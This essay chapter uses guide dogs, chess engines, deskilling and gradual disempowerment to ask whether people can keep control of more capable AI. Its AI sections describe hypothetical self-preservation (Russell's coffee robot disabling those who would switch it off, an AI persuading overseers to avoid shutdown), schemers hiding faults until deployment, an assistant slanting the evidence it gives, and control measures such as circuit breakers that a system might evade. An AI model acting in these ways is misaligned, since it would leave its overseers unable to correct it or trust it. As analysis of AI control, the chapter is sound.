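A blind person will follow a guide dog through traffic and trust it with her life, even though she is far more capable than the dog. If this means that the more capable party has submitted to the less capable one, it is a stronger counterexample than any leader with clever staff. A finance minister and her chief economist, for example, belong to the same species and differ fairly little in ability.

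Eitan, a guide dog handler, describes one such moment in the Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience* (2025). He and his dog, Luna, had walked the route hundreds of times. At one crossing he heard the beep of the pedestrian signal and told her to go forward, but she didn't move. When he tried again, she backed up slightly. Moments later a motorcycle sped through the red light. If Luna had obeyed, they would have been in its path.

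A guide dog school has an obvious reason to publish such a story, but owners tell researchers similar ones. Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues interviewed 63 British owners for *She's a dog at the end of the day* (2017), and the owners praised safe behaviour in traffic more than anything else. One owner's dog twice refused a command to go forward because a car was signalling a turn.

### How a dog qualifies

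A handler's trust rests on about two years of preparation. Guide Dogs, a British charity, breeds around 1,300 puppies a year, according to *Using the incidence and impact of behavioural conditions in guide dogs*. At The Seeing Eye, the oldest guide dog school in the United States, a puppy moves in with a volunteer at seven weeks old. It returns at about 14 months for four months of training with a sighted instructor, then trains for up to a month with its future blind partner. Among 1,401 British dogs, those that qualified did so at 22 months on average, while those that failed because of their behaviour left at 17 months (*An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome*).

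Many dogs never qualify. *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models* (Solomon, Shamis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 990 dogs about to start formal training in Israel. Only 314 became guide dogs or joined the breeding programme, and the remaining 676 went into other assistance work or left. *Rejections in an non-purpose bred assistance dog population* cites success rates of 30 to 50% at five American organisations. Each dog that qualifies costs tens of thousands of dollars.

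Trainers pay close attention to temperament. At the Israeli school, they use a 52-item checklist to score each dog from one to five on traits such as fear of strangers and sensitivity to noise, and they repeat it at several stages of the dog's development. Solomon and colleagues built a program to predict from these scores which dogs would succeed, and its predictions improved substantially when they added the trainers' written comments. The trainers had evidently noticed things that the checklist did not cover.

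Instructors also have to stop the dog from relying on their eyes. In the 1930s Jack Humphrey, The Seeing Eye's head trainer, made new instructors wear a blindfold day and night for their first month. Afterward, they had to keep acting as if they could not see. If the dog led an instructor too close to a pedestrian, the instructor had to walk into the pedestrian. Otherwise the dog would learn to respond to the instructor's swerve and ignore the obstacle.

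### Who knows the way

The handler has to know the route and give the directions, as BC and Alberta Guide Dogs' *Guide Dogs & Navigation* explains. The dog walks in a straight line, avoids obstacles and stops at kerbs. For *Wayfinding with Impaired Vision*, Blokland, van Loef and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Dutch instructors who teach blind people to get around. The instructors agreed that a client must know a route by heart before she walks it with a dog, because otherwise she will not know which command to give where. An instructor may start her with a Dog-Sim, a dog-sized cart that she holds and the instructor steers, so that her mistakes do not teach a real dog the wrong turn.

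A guide dog can make it harder for its handler to keep track of where she is. When a person using a white cane strikes a bollard, she learns where she is. A dog steers its handler round the bollard, which is faster and less tiring but removes that clue. According to Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture*, handlers make up for this by listening for landmarks such as a playground and by estimating how far they have walked.

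Guide dogs learn routes, though seldom after one trip. Gaunet and Besse (2019), in *Guide dogs' navigation after a single journey*, took 23 working guide dogs along unfamiliar paths once and then tested them with a blindfolded instructor holding the harness. Only seven dogs repeated a 298-metre path correctly, and ten found their way back along a 382-metre one. Trainers expect a dog and its owner to need three or four trips to learn a path of about that length. After that, the owner hardly needs to give directions. "If I say bank today, he'll take me straight there," one owner told Craigon and colleagues. Another said "I'd rather he didn't" about a dog that decided for itself where they were going.

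The second owner has a point. Blokland's group interviewed blind travellers for the first part of *Wayfinding with Impaired Vision*, and the drawback the travellers mentioned most often was that dogs can get lost too and lead their owners the wrong way. An owner who lets the dog remember the route for her may not notice a wrong turn. Depending on a dog or a machine is riskier for someone who can no longer check its work.

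The handler feels what the dog is doing through the handle of the harness. Pilot Dogs' *Obstacles* (2023) says that a dog's pace and pull usually change very little when it goes around an obstacle blocking part of the path, but that it often speeds up and pulls harder when something interesting distracts it. The handler can therefore often tell whether the dog changed course to guide her or to follow its own interest. Humphrey told his instructors never to step off before they felt the dog pull, because a blind person cannot know when it is safe to start.

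### Intelligent disobedience

Schools call a refusal like Luna's "intelligent disobedience". The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* defines it as ignoring a command that would endanger the handler, such as an order to cross against traffic or step off a subway platform when no train is there. When the school began to teach this, it broke with the German police-dog training of the time, which demanded unconditional obedience.

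The dog does not understand the danger as a person would. It cannot read traffic lights, and it may not know that its handler is blind. Discover's *Service dogs don't understand that their owners are blind* describes a study in which a French anthropologist filmed guide dogs and pet dogs asking for food. Both groups looked back and forth between the dish and the owner, although the guide dogs' owners could not see them. This is weak evidence, since a guide dog also lives among sighted people who respond to such looks.

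Guide dogs do not naturally look up as they walk, so they are more likely to miss a branch or sign at the height of the handler's head. Some of the owners whom Craigon and colleagues interviewed described their dogs as unpredictable in traffic and attributed this to fear, distraction or being close to home.

The partnership can still be safer than either party alone, because the two make different mistakes. The handler relies on hearing and the dog can see, so a quiet electric car may fool her without fooling the dog. Suppose she misjudges the traffic at one crossing in 500 and the dog misses one dangerous vehicle in 50. If the mistakes are unrelated, both will fail at only one crossing in 25,000. A dog that always trusted her judgement would add no protection.

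### One street crossing

Three American schools give handlers much the same instructions for crossing a road. The table combines Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023) with advice from The Seeing Eye and Guide Dogs for the Blind.

| Decision | Whose it is | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Where to go, and by which route | Handler | Her plans, and a route she knows by heart |
| To stop at the kerb | Dog | Its training; it needs no command |
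| Which way to face | Handler | The sound of traffic running alongside her, and the feel of the kerb or ramp underfoot |
| What kind of junction it is | Handler | Whether there are lights or a stop sign, how long the lights take to change, and whether cars can turn across her path |
| When to say "forward" | Handler | The moment when traffic starts to move parallel to the crossing |
| Whether to step into the road | Dog | Whether a car is turning or running the light; if so, it stays put |
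| What to do after a refusal | Handler | She praises the dog, lets it watch the vehicle, listens again and repeats the command when the road seems clear |
| Whether to stop or back up halfway | Dog | Any vehicle that comes too close |
| When to carry on to the far side | Either | The dog may continue on its own, or the handler may say "curb" |
| Where to go next | Handler | Her plans again |

The handler makes most of the decisions, but the dog makes two on which the handler's life may depend: whether to step into the road and whether to stop halfway. In both, the dog judges whether something the handler has already chosen to do is safe. BC and Alberta Guide Dogs calls the arrangement a "50/50 partnership". That may fairly describe how they divide the work, but the handler has more control because the dog has no say in why they are crossing the road.

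### Who takes the lead

In 2001, Naderi, Miklósi and colleagues measured how blind owners and their guide dogs divide the work of walking together. According to Infopet's *Co-operative interactions between blind persons and their dogs*, they filmed 20 owners in Britain and 14 in Hungary walking with their dogs, and noted which partner began each action. The owners tended to begin the starts, turns, slowdowns and stops, while the dogs took charge of avoiding obstacles. The partners often took turns leading, although a dog might begin three or four actions in a row. Some dogs began more actions than their owners and others began fewer, but no dog or owner began more than 80% of a pair's actions.

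These figures show that neither partner simply follows the other, but they do not show who is in control, because they only count actions such as stepping round a bin. The researchers distinguish these actions from the overall programme, such as a trip to a shop, and point out that the dog does not know what the owner plans. Even if the dog began 80% of the actions, the owner would still have chosen the trip.

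The same researchers also sent 18 guide dogs with their blind owners and 13 pet dogs with their blindfolded owners through an obstacle course. The guide dogs and their owners were faster and made fewer mistakes, but the difference was smaller than one might expect. The researchers think that dogs partly inherit the ability to take turns at leading, because people favoured it during domestication. So, as with the mother and baby, some of what makes the relationship work is very old. But people did much to shape dogs, whereas a baby had no part in shaping its mother's instincts.

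A more recent study, Huopalainen and Satama's *He gives me everything all the time, and I feel bad* (2026), published in Human Relations, puts greater weight on the dog's role. It used interviews, observation and photographs to study 13 assistance dog teams. One participant had trained assistance dogs for 20 years while sighted and was used to dogs that obeyed every command, so getting a guide dog after going blind was a shock. "I realized I had to relinquish control and trust the dog," the handler said, as quoted in Optometry Times' *Research highlights guide dogs’ decision-making in supporting visually-impaired handlers* (2026).

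The handler did give up the certainty that the dog would obey, but in the terms used here this was delegation. The dog gained some autonomy over how to get somewhere safely, while the handler still chose the destination and could stop using the dog. Blokland and colleagues also write that clients must "relinquish some degree of control", and some find this harder than others.

Satama goes further in the University of Turku's *Assistance dogs interpret needs of the person they assist non-verbally* (2026), which describes the dogs as care professionals whose instructions people must follow. Her example is a person with diabetes who has to rely on a dog to detect changes in blood sugar. But a person who checks their blood sugar after a dog's alert is acting on information, as they would with a smoke alarm, and they value the warning because they already want to stay well.

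Satama also saw a dog that had been told to lie still creep off towards another dog without its blind owner noticing. She took this as a sign that the dog had a will of its own, and she is probably right. Some of a dog's wishes conflict with its job.

### The four questions

The person is more capable than the dog at nearly everything, including planning, using language and learning from other people. The dog's narrow advantage is that it can see what is coming and react to it. The person sets the destination. The school has also used breeding and training to shape what the dog wants, and it treats the dog's remaining interest in food, smells and other dogs as a fault if it interferes with work.

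People can end the arrangement, and they often do. Lloyd, Budge and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of the Complexities of Successful and Unsuccessful Guide Dog Matching*, asked 50 people about 118 partnerships. Forty-three of the dogs had gone back to the school before retirement age, 26 because of their behaviour, 14 because of physical problems such as poor health, and three for reasons related to the handler. Ending a partnership can leave a handler less mobile, and some handlers had kept a dog they considered a poor match. A partnership may also end because a dog refuses to work, but only if people then decide to retire it.

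The partnership lasts because the handler wants to get about and the dog has its training, its attachment to her and its need for food. The school also supports both of them and sometimes owns the dog. The dogs that Gaunet and Besse studied, for example, belonged to a French school that lent them to their handlers.

The person therefore delegates to the dog and depends on it, but keeps control. The more capable species is still in charge, so the partnership is not a counterexample to the claim from precedent.

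Luna blocked Eitan's command against his wishes, which sounds like part of the definition of control. But she blocked only one step of a journey he had chosen, and she kept him safe by doing so. People had taught her to refuse in such cases, and Eitan could have put down the harness and used a cane.

A more serious difficulty is that the handler can dismiss the dog before or after a mistake, but this does not help her in the second or two when it is leading her in front of a car. She accepts this risk because the school has tested the dog and because a guide dog's mistakes, though they can kill her, do not prevent other people from correcting the next dog.

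### If AI is the dog

The comparison with AI can run in two directions. In the more natural one, AI is the dog and people are the handlers. Cohen, Grimm and colleagues (2025), in *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together*, note that researchers increasingly use human-animal teams as a metaphor for human-machine teams. In their guide dog example, the person thinks and decides, while the dog senses and responds. A machine with a narrow advantage could fit the dog's role well, and its designers can learn from the methods of guide dog schools.

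One lesson is to make trust depend on testing, and to keep testing after the machine starts work. Even careful schools qualify some dogs that later prove unsuitable. About 70% of the British dogs that qualify reach a normal retirement, but schools withdraw about 14% for health reasons and 16% because of their behaviour, according to *A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors*. Some of these behavioural problems may have been missed in testing, and others may have developed later. Unlike the Schemers in Ajeya Cotra's story, a dog that is afraid of buses cannot decide to hide its fear until it has qualified.

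Sheepdogs are easier to supervise, because a farmer can watch the flock and correct the dog as soon as it makes a mistake. Australian farmers surveyed in *Environmental Factors Associated with Success Rates of Australian Stock Herding Dogs* estimated that 80% of the dogs they acquired for herding became successful workers, a much higher rate than at the Israeli and American schools. Farmers' estimates are not directly comparable with school records, but it makes sense to set a stricter standard when the person relying on the dog cannot watch it work. People who supervise an AI whose work they cannot follow have the same reason to be strict as a blind handler does.

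Guide dog schools select for temperament as well as skill. AI developers can similarly train several versions of a system and keep the one that behaves best, though the Israeli trainers' comments suggest that they should not rely only on the scores. Selecting well would be harder with AI, because dog trainers know a great deal about what a nervous or aggressive dog looks like and have many generations of dogs to learn from.

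The guide dog also shows the value of an assistant that can refuse, because an AI that carried out every instruction would carry out the mistaken ones too. But a guide dog's disobedience is safe partly because it is limited. The dog usually stands still or backs up, and the handler can try again a moment later. It does not take her somewhere else for her own good, and schools would reject a dog that bit people to keep them from removing its harness. Stuart Russell's coffee robot, which disables anyone who might switch it off, is disobedient in the same way as the dog that bites. Designers would want a machine that can refuse a dangerous order but will still accept correction.

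The comparison fails once the assistant is more capable in every area. Suppose a guide dog could also read street signs, manage its handler's money and argue with her about where to go. She would still choose the destination, but she would base her choice on information from the dog. If the dog preferred one shop, it might tell her only good things about that one. She could put down the harness at any time, but the dog would control most of the evidence about whether she should. A real guide dog is safe to depend on largely because it cannot do any of this.

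### If people are the dog

In the other version of the comparison, AI is the more capable handler and people are the dog, kept on because they supply something the AI lacks. At first this might be physical labour, the legal right to sign a contract or knowledge of what people want. The arrangement would be secure only if the AI kept needing it and could not get it elsewhere.

Guide dogs' own position is not secure, because engineers are already working on replacements, as Popular Science's *Robots can't replace guide dogs* describes. One company, Glide, sells a wheeled device that uses AI to guide people with impaired vision, and Boston Dynamics has connected its dog-like robot, Spot, to Google's Gemini model so that it can follow written instructions. The article concludes that real dogs are still much better, mainly because they can read people's moods and gestures. But if a robot learns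 to do that as well, handlers may choose it for the same reasons that farmers replaced their horses. Unlike a blind person, who cannot restore their own sight, a capable AI might be able to build whatever it lacked.

Even an irreplaceable guide dog is not in charge. People decide which dogs will breed and neuter most of the others. They move a young dog from its volunteer family to a kennel, choose its handler and decide when it will retire. Many guide dogs seem to have good lives, and their handlers care about them. One of Huopalainen and Satama's participants felt bad about being unable to throw a ball for the dog. People in a guide dog's position would similarly depend on an AI's goodwill.

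A more hopeful version would give people only the dog's power to refuse. A handler accepts her dog's refusal because it can see something she cannot. Similarly, an AI might stop when people objected if it understood that they knew better than it did what they wanted. Formal models of deference build on this idea. But a handler who became sure she could judge traffic better than her dog would stop listening to it, and the dog could do nothing about that. An AI that became equally sure of itself might stop listening to people, unless its designers had given it some other reason to defer.

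## Calculators, chess engines and autopilots

A guide dog has one narrow advantage over its handler, but people also own machines that outperform them in many ways. A cheap calculator does sums faster and more accurately than any mathematician. Stockfish, a free chess program that runs on a phone, would beat the world champion. Autopilots fly most of a typical airline journey. None of these machines has taken control of its owner. Critics of the claim from precedent conclude that a more capable AI need not take control either, because it would still be a tool without ambitions.

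The four questions are easy to answer for a chess engine. It is far better than its owner at chess and useless at everything else. The owner decides whether to play and can close the program mid-game. Nothing is needed to keep the owner in control, because the engine has no aims that freedom would serve.

The engine and the calculator have only narrow advantages, though, so neither is a counterexample to the claim from precedent. The tool reply also depends on the claim that people can keep adding such advantages until a machine outdoes them at nearly everything, and it will still be a tool. AI Impacts offers some evidence for this when arguing against its own case for worry. It says that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when the software makes many decisions while carrying out their wishes. For example, an airline may let programs set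 its fares and assign its crews, but its managers still run the airline.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the fullest version of the reply that AI is a tool. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so.

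They begin by replacing intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and technology. This fits the evidence from children and apes. Narayanan made the point again in October 2026, in the *Intelligence Isn't Power* episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

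If technology is what makes people powerful, then AI adds to human power. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare an AI acting alone with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent. They accept that chess is an exception but expect few real tasks to be like it. In chess, people calculate so slowly that a grandmaster with an engine can hardly do better than play whatever the engine recommends. Where speed matters in real tasks, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole.

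The chess exception deserves more attention than they give it. The grandmaster adds almost nothing to the team but still controls it, since she can close the laptop. She has that control because the engine does nothing to stop her, not because of her own skill or the strength she gains from the engine's help. If an AI with goals of its own were as far ahead of people at business and politics as Stockfish is at chess, people and the AI would make a formidable team, but it isn't obvious that the people would control it.

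Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is to prevent AI systems from gaining that much power. They describe the danger as a chain in which greater capability leads to greater power, and power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence, they say, are pessimistic about keeping power from very capable systems, and so try to make powerful systems want the right things. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power, using methods that engineers already apply elsewhere:

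- giving a system access only to the data and equipment that its task requires;
- adding circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold;
- making its actions reversible;
- auditing it before use and at intervals afterwards;
- having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable but less reliable ones.

The last of these would itself be a case of the less capable controlling the more capable. They are less confident in having a person approve every decision, because that person will either start approving decisions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor.

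These precautions are sensible, and many have a long record in other industries, though mostly with systems that were not trying to get around them. Stock exchanges tightened their circuit breakers after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, but the trading programs were not trying to disable them. Circuit breakers might work less well on a system that had a reason to avoid them.

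The 2026 updates keep the argument but state its limits more plainly. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan compared knowledge workers to crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. He said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself, though he was not very worried about that possibility. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called for a broad portfolio of defences against AI risks, in which society's resilience would become central and alignment, meaning work on getting AI to do what people intend, would be only one part.

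### Two predictions

If human experts are already close to the best possible performance at most tasks, no machine can get far ahead of them at those tasks. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both tasks matter for control, because an AI that was much better than people at them could anticipate its overseers' plans or talk them out of those plans.

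They argue that skilled forecasters have little room to improve because chance plays such a large part in politics. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that forecasting does not benefit from massive computation as chess does, so a trained team with fairly simple software can do nearly as well as anything could. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting. They replied that they had never claimed a biological limit, because better data and training improve human forecasts too.

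Researchers usually measure forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.09, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its continually updated test. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081, and the best AI model scored 0.101. By extending the trend, the institute estimated that AI would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

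*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams with their own software at forecasting geopolitical events, so merely matching those teams would not falsify the forecasting prediction. Many ForecastBench questions also concern things like share prices and temperatures rather than geopolitical events. A large, lasting AI lead over such teams on political questions would refute the prediction, and a tie that lasted for years would support it.

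The evidence on persuasion is more striking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Most of the human persuaders were competing for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them. The table gives the shifts in participants' ratings, in percentage points, relative to people who had chatted about something non-political.

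| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against an AI slowed to human speed | 9.7 | 0.0 |

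The AI's advantage came from speed. It normally replied with 294 words in less than a second, whereas the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to human length and pace, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Human slowness mattered a good deal here, although Narayanan and Kapoor had written that it is irrelevant in most areas.

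These three experiments did not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, though, because changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's own interest. The fourth came closer by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a professional fundraising firm. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed this kind of test when another study asked people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, pointing out that people often donate voluntarily. They made that objection more than a year earlier, so they did not change the prediction to escape the result.

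In another experiment, quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and a Claude model was better than paid human persuaders at steering them towards wrong ones. This comes even closer to testing the prediction about self-interest. However, the persuaders had no special training, and the quiz-takers were following bad advice rather than knowingly giving something up, so the prediction still lacks a proper test. The more general idea behind it, that skilled people are near the limit of what persuasion can do, looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

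When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about elections if people talk to such systems only occasionally, but less so about oversight, because a system trying to avoid a shutdown might need to convince its overseer only briefly.

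### Tools and agents

Anoush Margaryan, a visiting research fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues in *AI is not an agent* (2025) that it is a mistake to call AI an agent, as the historian Yuval Noah Harari does. She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, and can examine and adjust its own conduct. She says machines currently cannot do this, so AI should remain a tool that serves purposes people choose.

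Her definition suits questions about moral responsibility, but a system can be dangerous without meeting it. Stuart Russell's coffee robot can disable a person just by choosing steps that lead to its goal, whether or not it has intentions in a deeper sense.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a more practical distinction between tools and agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). In his account, both work out which action would best achieve some goal, but a tool shows the user the answer, along with the reasons and alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it calculates the fastest route and the driver can ignore it. Karnofsky asked why anyone would need to build a superintelligent agent if a superintelligent tool could offer similar benefits and leave the decisions to people.

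Very little separates a tool from an agent, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by connecting its recommendations to something that acts on them. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition will push people to do so. A trading firm whose staff approve every trade will lose to one whose program trades by itself. Agents should also become better at thinking, since a system that can choose what to read, which experiments to run and how long to spend on a problem will learn more than one that waits for instructions. Each company therefore has a reason to remove people from the process, even if every company would prefer that none did.

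Developments since then have mostly supported Gwern's view. In a joint statement summarised in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), both sides agreed that AI will be mostly tool-like until much stronger systems arrive. But Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, accepted that AI agents can already do some kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help.

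Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to limit this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, known for its caution, became the leader in safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also give a counterexample in social media, where companies competed to make their feeds depend more on recommendation algorithms and neither customers nor regulators did much to stop them. They explain the difference partly by how easily people can trace the harm. It is easy to tell which company's car crashed, but researchers still disagree about social media's effects on society.

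The same explanation suggests that the market will prevent sudden, obvious losses of control but not gradual ones. If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records, its managers will quickly put a person back in charge. But thousands of companies that each let AI make a few more decisions every year won't learn from any single accident that they have gone too far.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) also wants AI to remain a tool but does not trust the market to keep it one. He worries most about systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and argues that people can keep control if governments prevent that combination. He proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for companies whose systems have all three properties. The caps should be easier to enforce because few companies make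 the specialised chips, but governments would have to resist the pressure Gwern describes for as long as the caps were needed.

In Aguirre's view, AI will stay a tool only if people decide to keep it one. If he is right, the tool reply needs more than the fact that AI is a tool today, because that fact is no reason to expect people to make that decision. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they call their thesis a prescription as well as a prediction.

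### When people lose the skill

People can also lose control of a machine that stays a tool. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, and left two co-pilots to fly by hand. The false airspeed readings lasted less than a minute. But one co-pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and nobody in the cockpit recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigators, the BEA, reported in 2012 that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

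The co-pilots had full authority over the aircraft, and the autopilot did not interfere, but they had too little practice at flying by hand to use that authority. Airlines had good reason to rely on autopilots, which have helped make flying much safer, but a pilot who seldom flies by hand may not have to until there is an emergency.

Some evidence suggests that doctors can lose skills quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared how often the doctors, working without AI, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, before and after the centres introduced the technology.

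| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% means doctors working without AI found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per thousand. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts pay less attention without them. But the study was observational, and the last row shows that even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before they started using it, so something else may have changed as well. They were also doing far more colonoscopies, and may just have been busier.

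People who defend the tool view share this concern. Margaryan warns against becoming too dependent on AI tools. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they have not mastered and then lose what little skill they had. He tries to learn a task himself before handing it over. He also avoids giving an agent a job and accepting whatever comes back, because he thinks this habit would lead people to give up control gradually.

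Losing a skill to a machine becomes dangerous when nobody can check the machine and stopping it would do serious harm. Many people can no longer do long division, but they have not ceded control to their calculators. Anyone who doubts a result can try another calculator, and plenty of people could still check it by hand.

A hospital could cede control to AI through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable. At first its doctors use AI as a second opinion and could easily manage without it. Twenty years later, most of them have never worked without it. The hospital can still cancel the contract, but its patients would suffer, so it never does. When the AI and a doctor disagree, the hospital sides with the AI because it is usually right. By then the managers have no practical way to correct the system, even though it has never disobeyed anyone.

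### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI stages a takeover. Economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. If AI does the work instead, people will lose that source of influence.

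| System | What it needs from people now | What could change if AI supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, and the spending that wages allow | Wages shrink, and companies produce less for ordinary people |
| State | Taxes, soldiers and officials | A government can pay for and defend itself without its citizens' cooperation |
| Culture | Writing, art, argument and conversation | Ideas spread because they suit AI systems, whether or not they are good for people |

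Changes in one system would speed up changes in the others. For example, companies that earned their money through AI could lobby for laws that favour AI, and a culture made largely by AI could make those laws seem natural. Competition would make these changes hard to stop, since a country that kept people in their jobs might fall behind one that did not.

Much of the influence at stake isn't written into any constitution. MacArthur could not count on his troops to turn against Truman, but an army of obedient machines would follow whoever gave the orders. Workers also can't win concessions by striking if their employer doesn't need them.

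One objection is that this could not happen if AI systems did what their owners wanted, because a loyal and very capable adviser would notice that its owner was losing power and suggest a remedy. That would help with some of the problem, but much of it is collective. A factory owner may understand that replacing workers with machines weakens people's influence in general, and still do it because a competitor has. Good advisers could help owners negotiate a common limit, but only if enough owners wanted one.

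Another objection is that people can have power without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work and fight in no wars, yet democracies treat them rather well because they vote. This is good evidence that economic weakness doesn't lead straight to political weakness. But pensioners are also protected by younger adults who love them, expect to grow old themselves and are still needed. If nobody's work were needed, everybody would be in the pensioners' position without that protection.

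Narayanan and Kapoor would add that such changes take decades, which leaves time to correct them. In his Seoul keynote, Narayanan said that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems were aligned. He thinks governments should prevent it, and he objects to people who treat it as inevitable and hope that alignment will make it safe. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry. A law against AI owning companies might be fairly easy to enforce, but it would be much harder to stop human owners from doing whatever an AI recommends. If most owners did that, people would be in charge only in name.

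Oil has already given some governments an income that does not depend on their citizens' work. Saudi Arabia's government has long been funded mainly by oil and gives its people little say. Norway was already a democracy with strong courts, parties and trade unions when it found its first large oil field in 1969, and it has remained a democracy. Two countries are too few to be conclusive, but the contrast suggests that people would be more likely to keep their influence if they secured it in law while governments and companies still needed their work.

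## AI agents in 2026

People who reply that AI is a tool assume that AI systems have no autonomy. That was a fair description of a chatbot that answered one question and waited for the next. AI companies now also offer agents, which are language models that can act through software. A user gives an agent a task, and it runs programs, edits files, reads the results and keeps going until it finishes or gives up.

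### Four degrees of autonomy

"No autonomy" can mean several things, because a system may make many decisions about one part of its work and none about another. Suppose a company wants its website to load faster.

| Degree of autonomy | What the system does about the website | Do AI agents do this in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out steps | Runs the commands that an engineer typed | Yes, like ordinary software |
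| Choosing steps | Decides which files to read, what to change and how to test the change | Yes, though they often fail at longer tasks |
| Choosing subgoals | Decides that it first needs a program for measuring delays, and writes one | Yes, but unevenly |
| Choosing final goals | Abandons the website for something it values more | There is no good evidence of it |

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and a subgoal because it helps achieve something else. There is no sharp distinction between a step and a subgoal, but large subgoals deserve separate attention because some, such as getting access to more computers, are the kind that instrumental convergence predicts.

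### How long a task can they finish?

The best-known measure of how well agents choose their steps comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR pays skilled people to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

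METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. Nor does an agent have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

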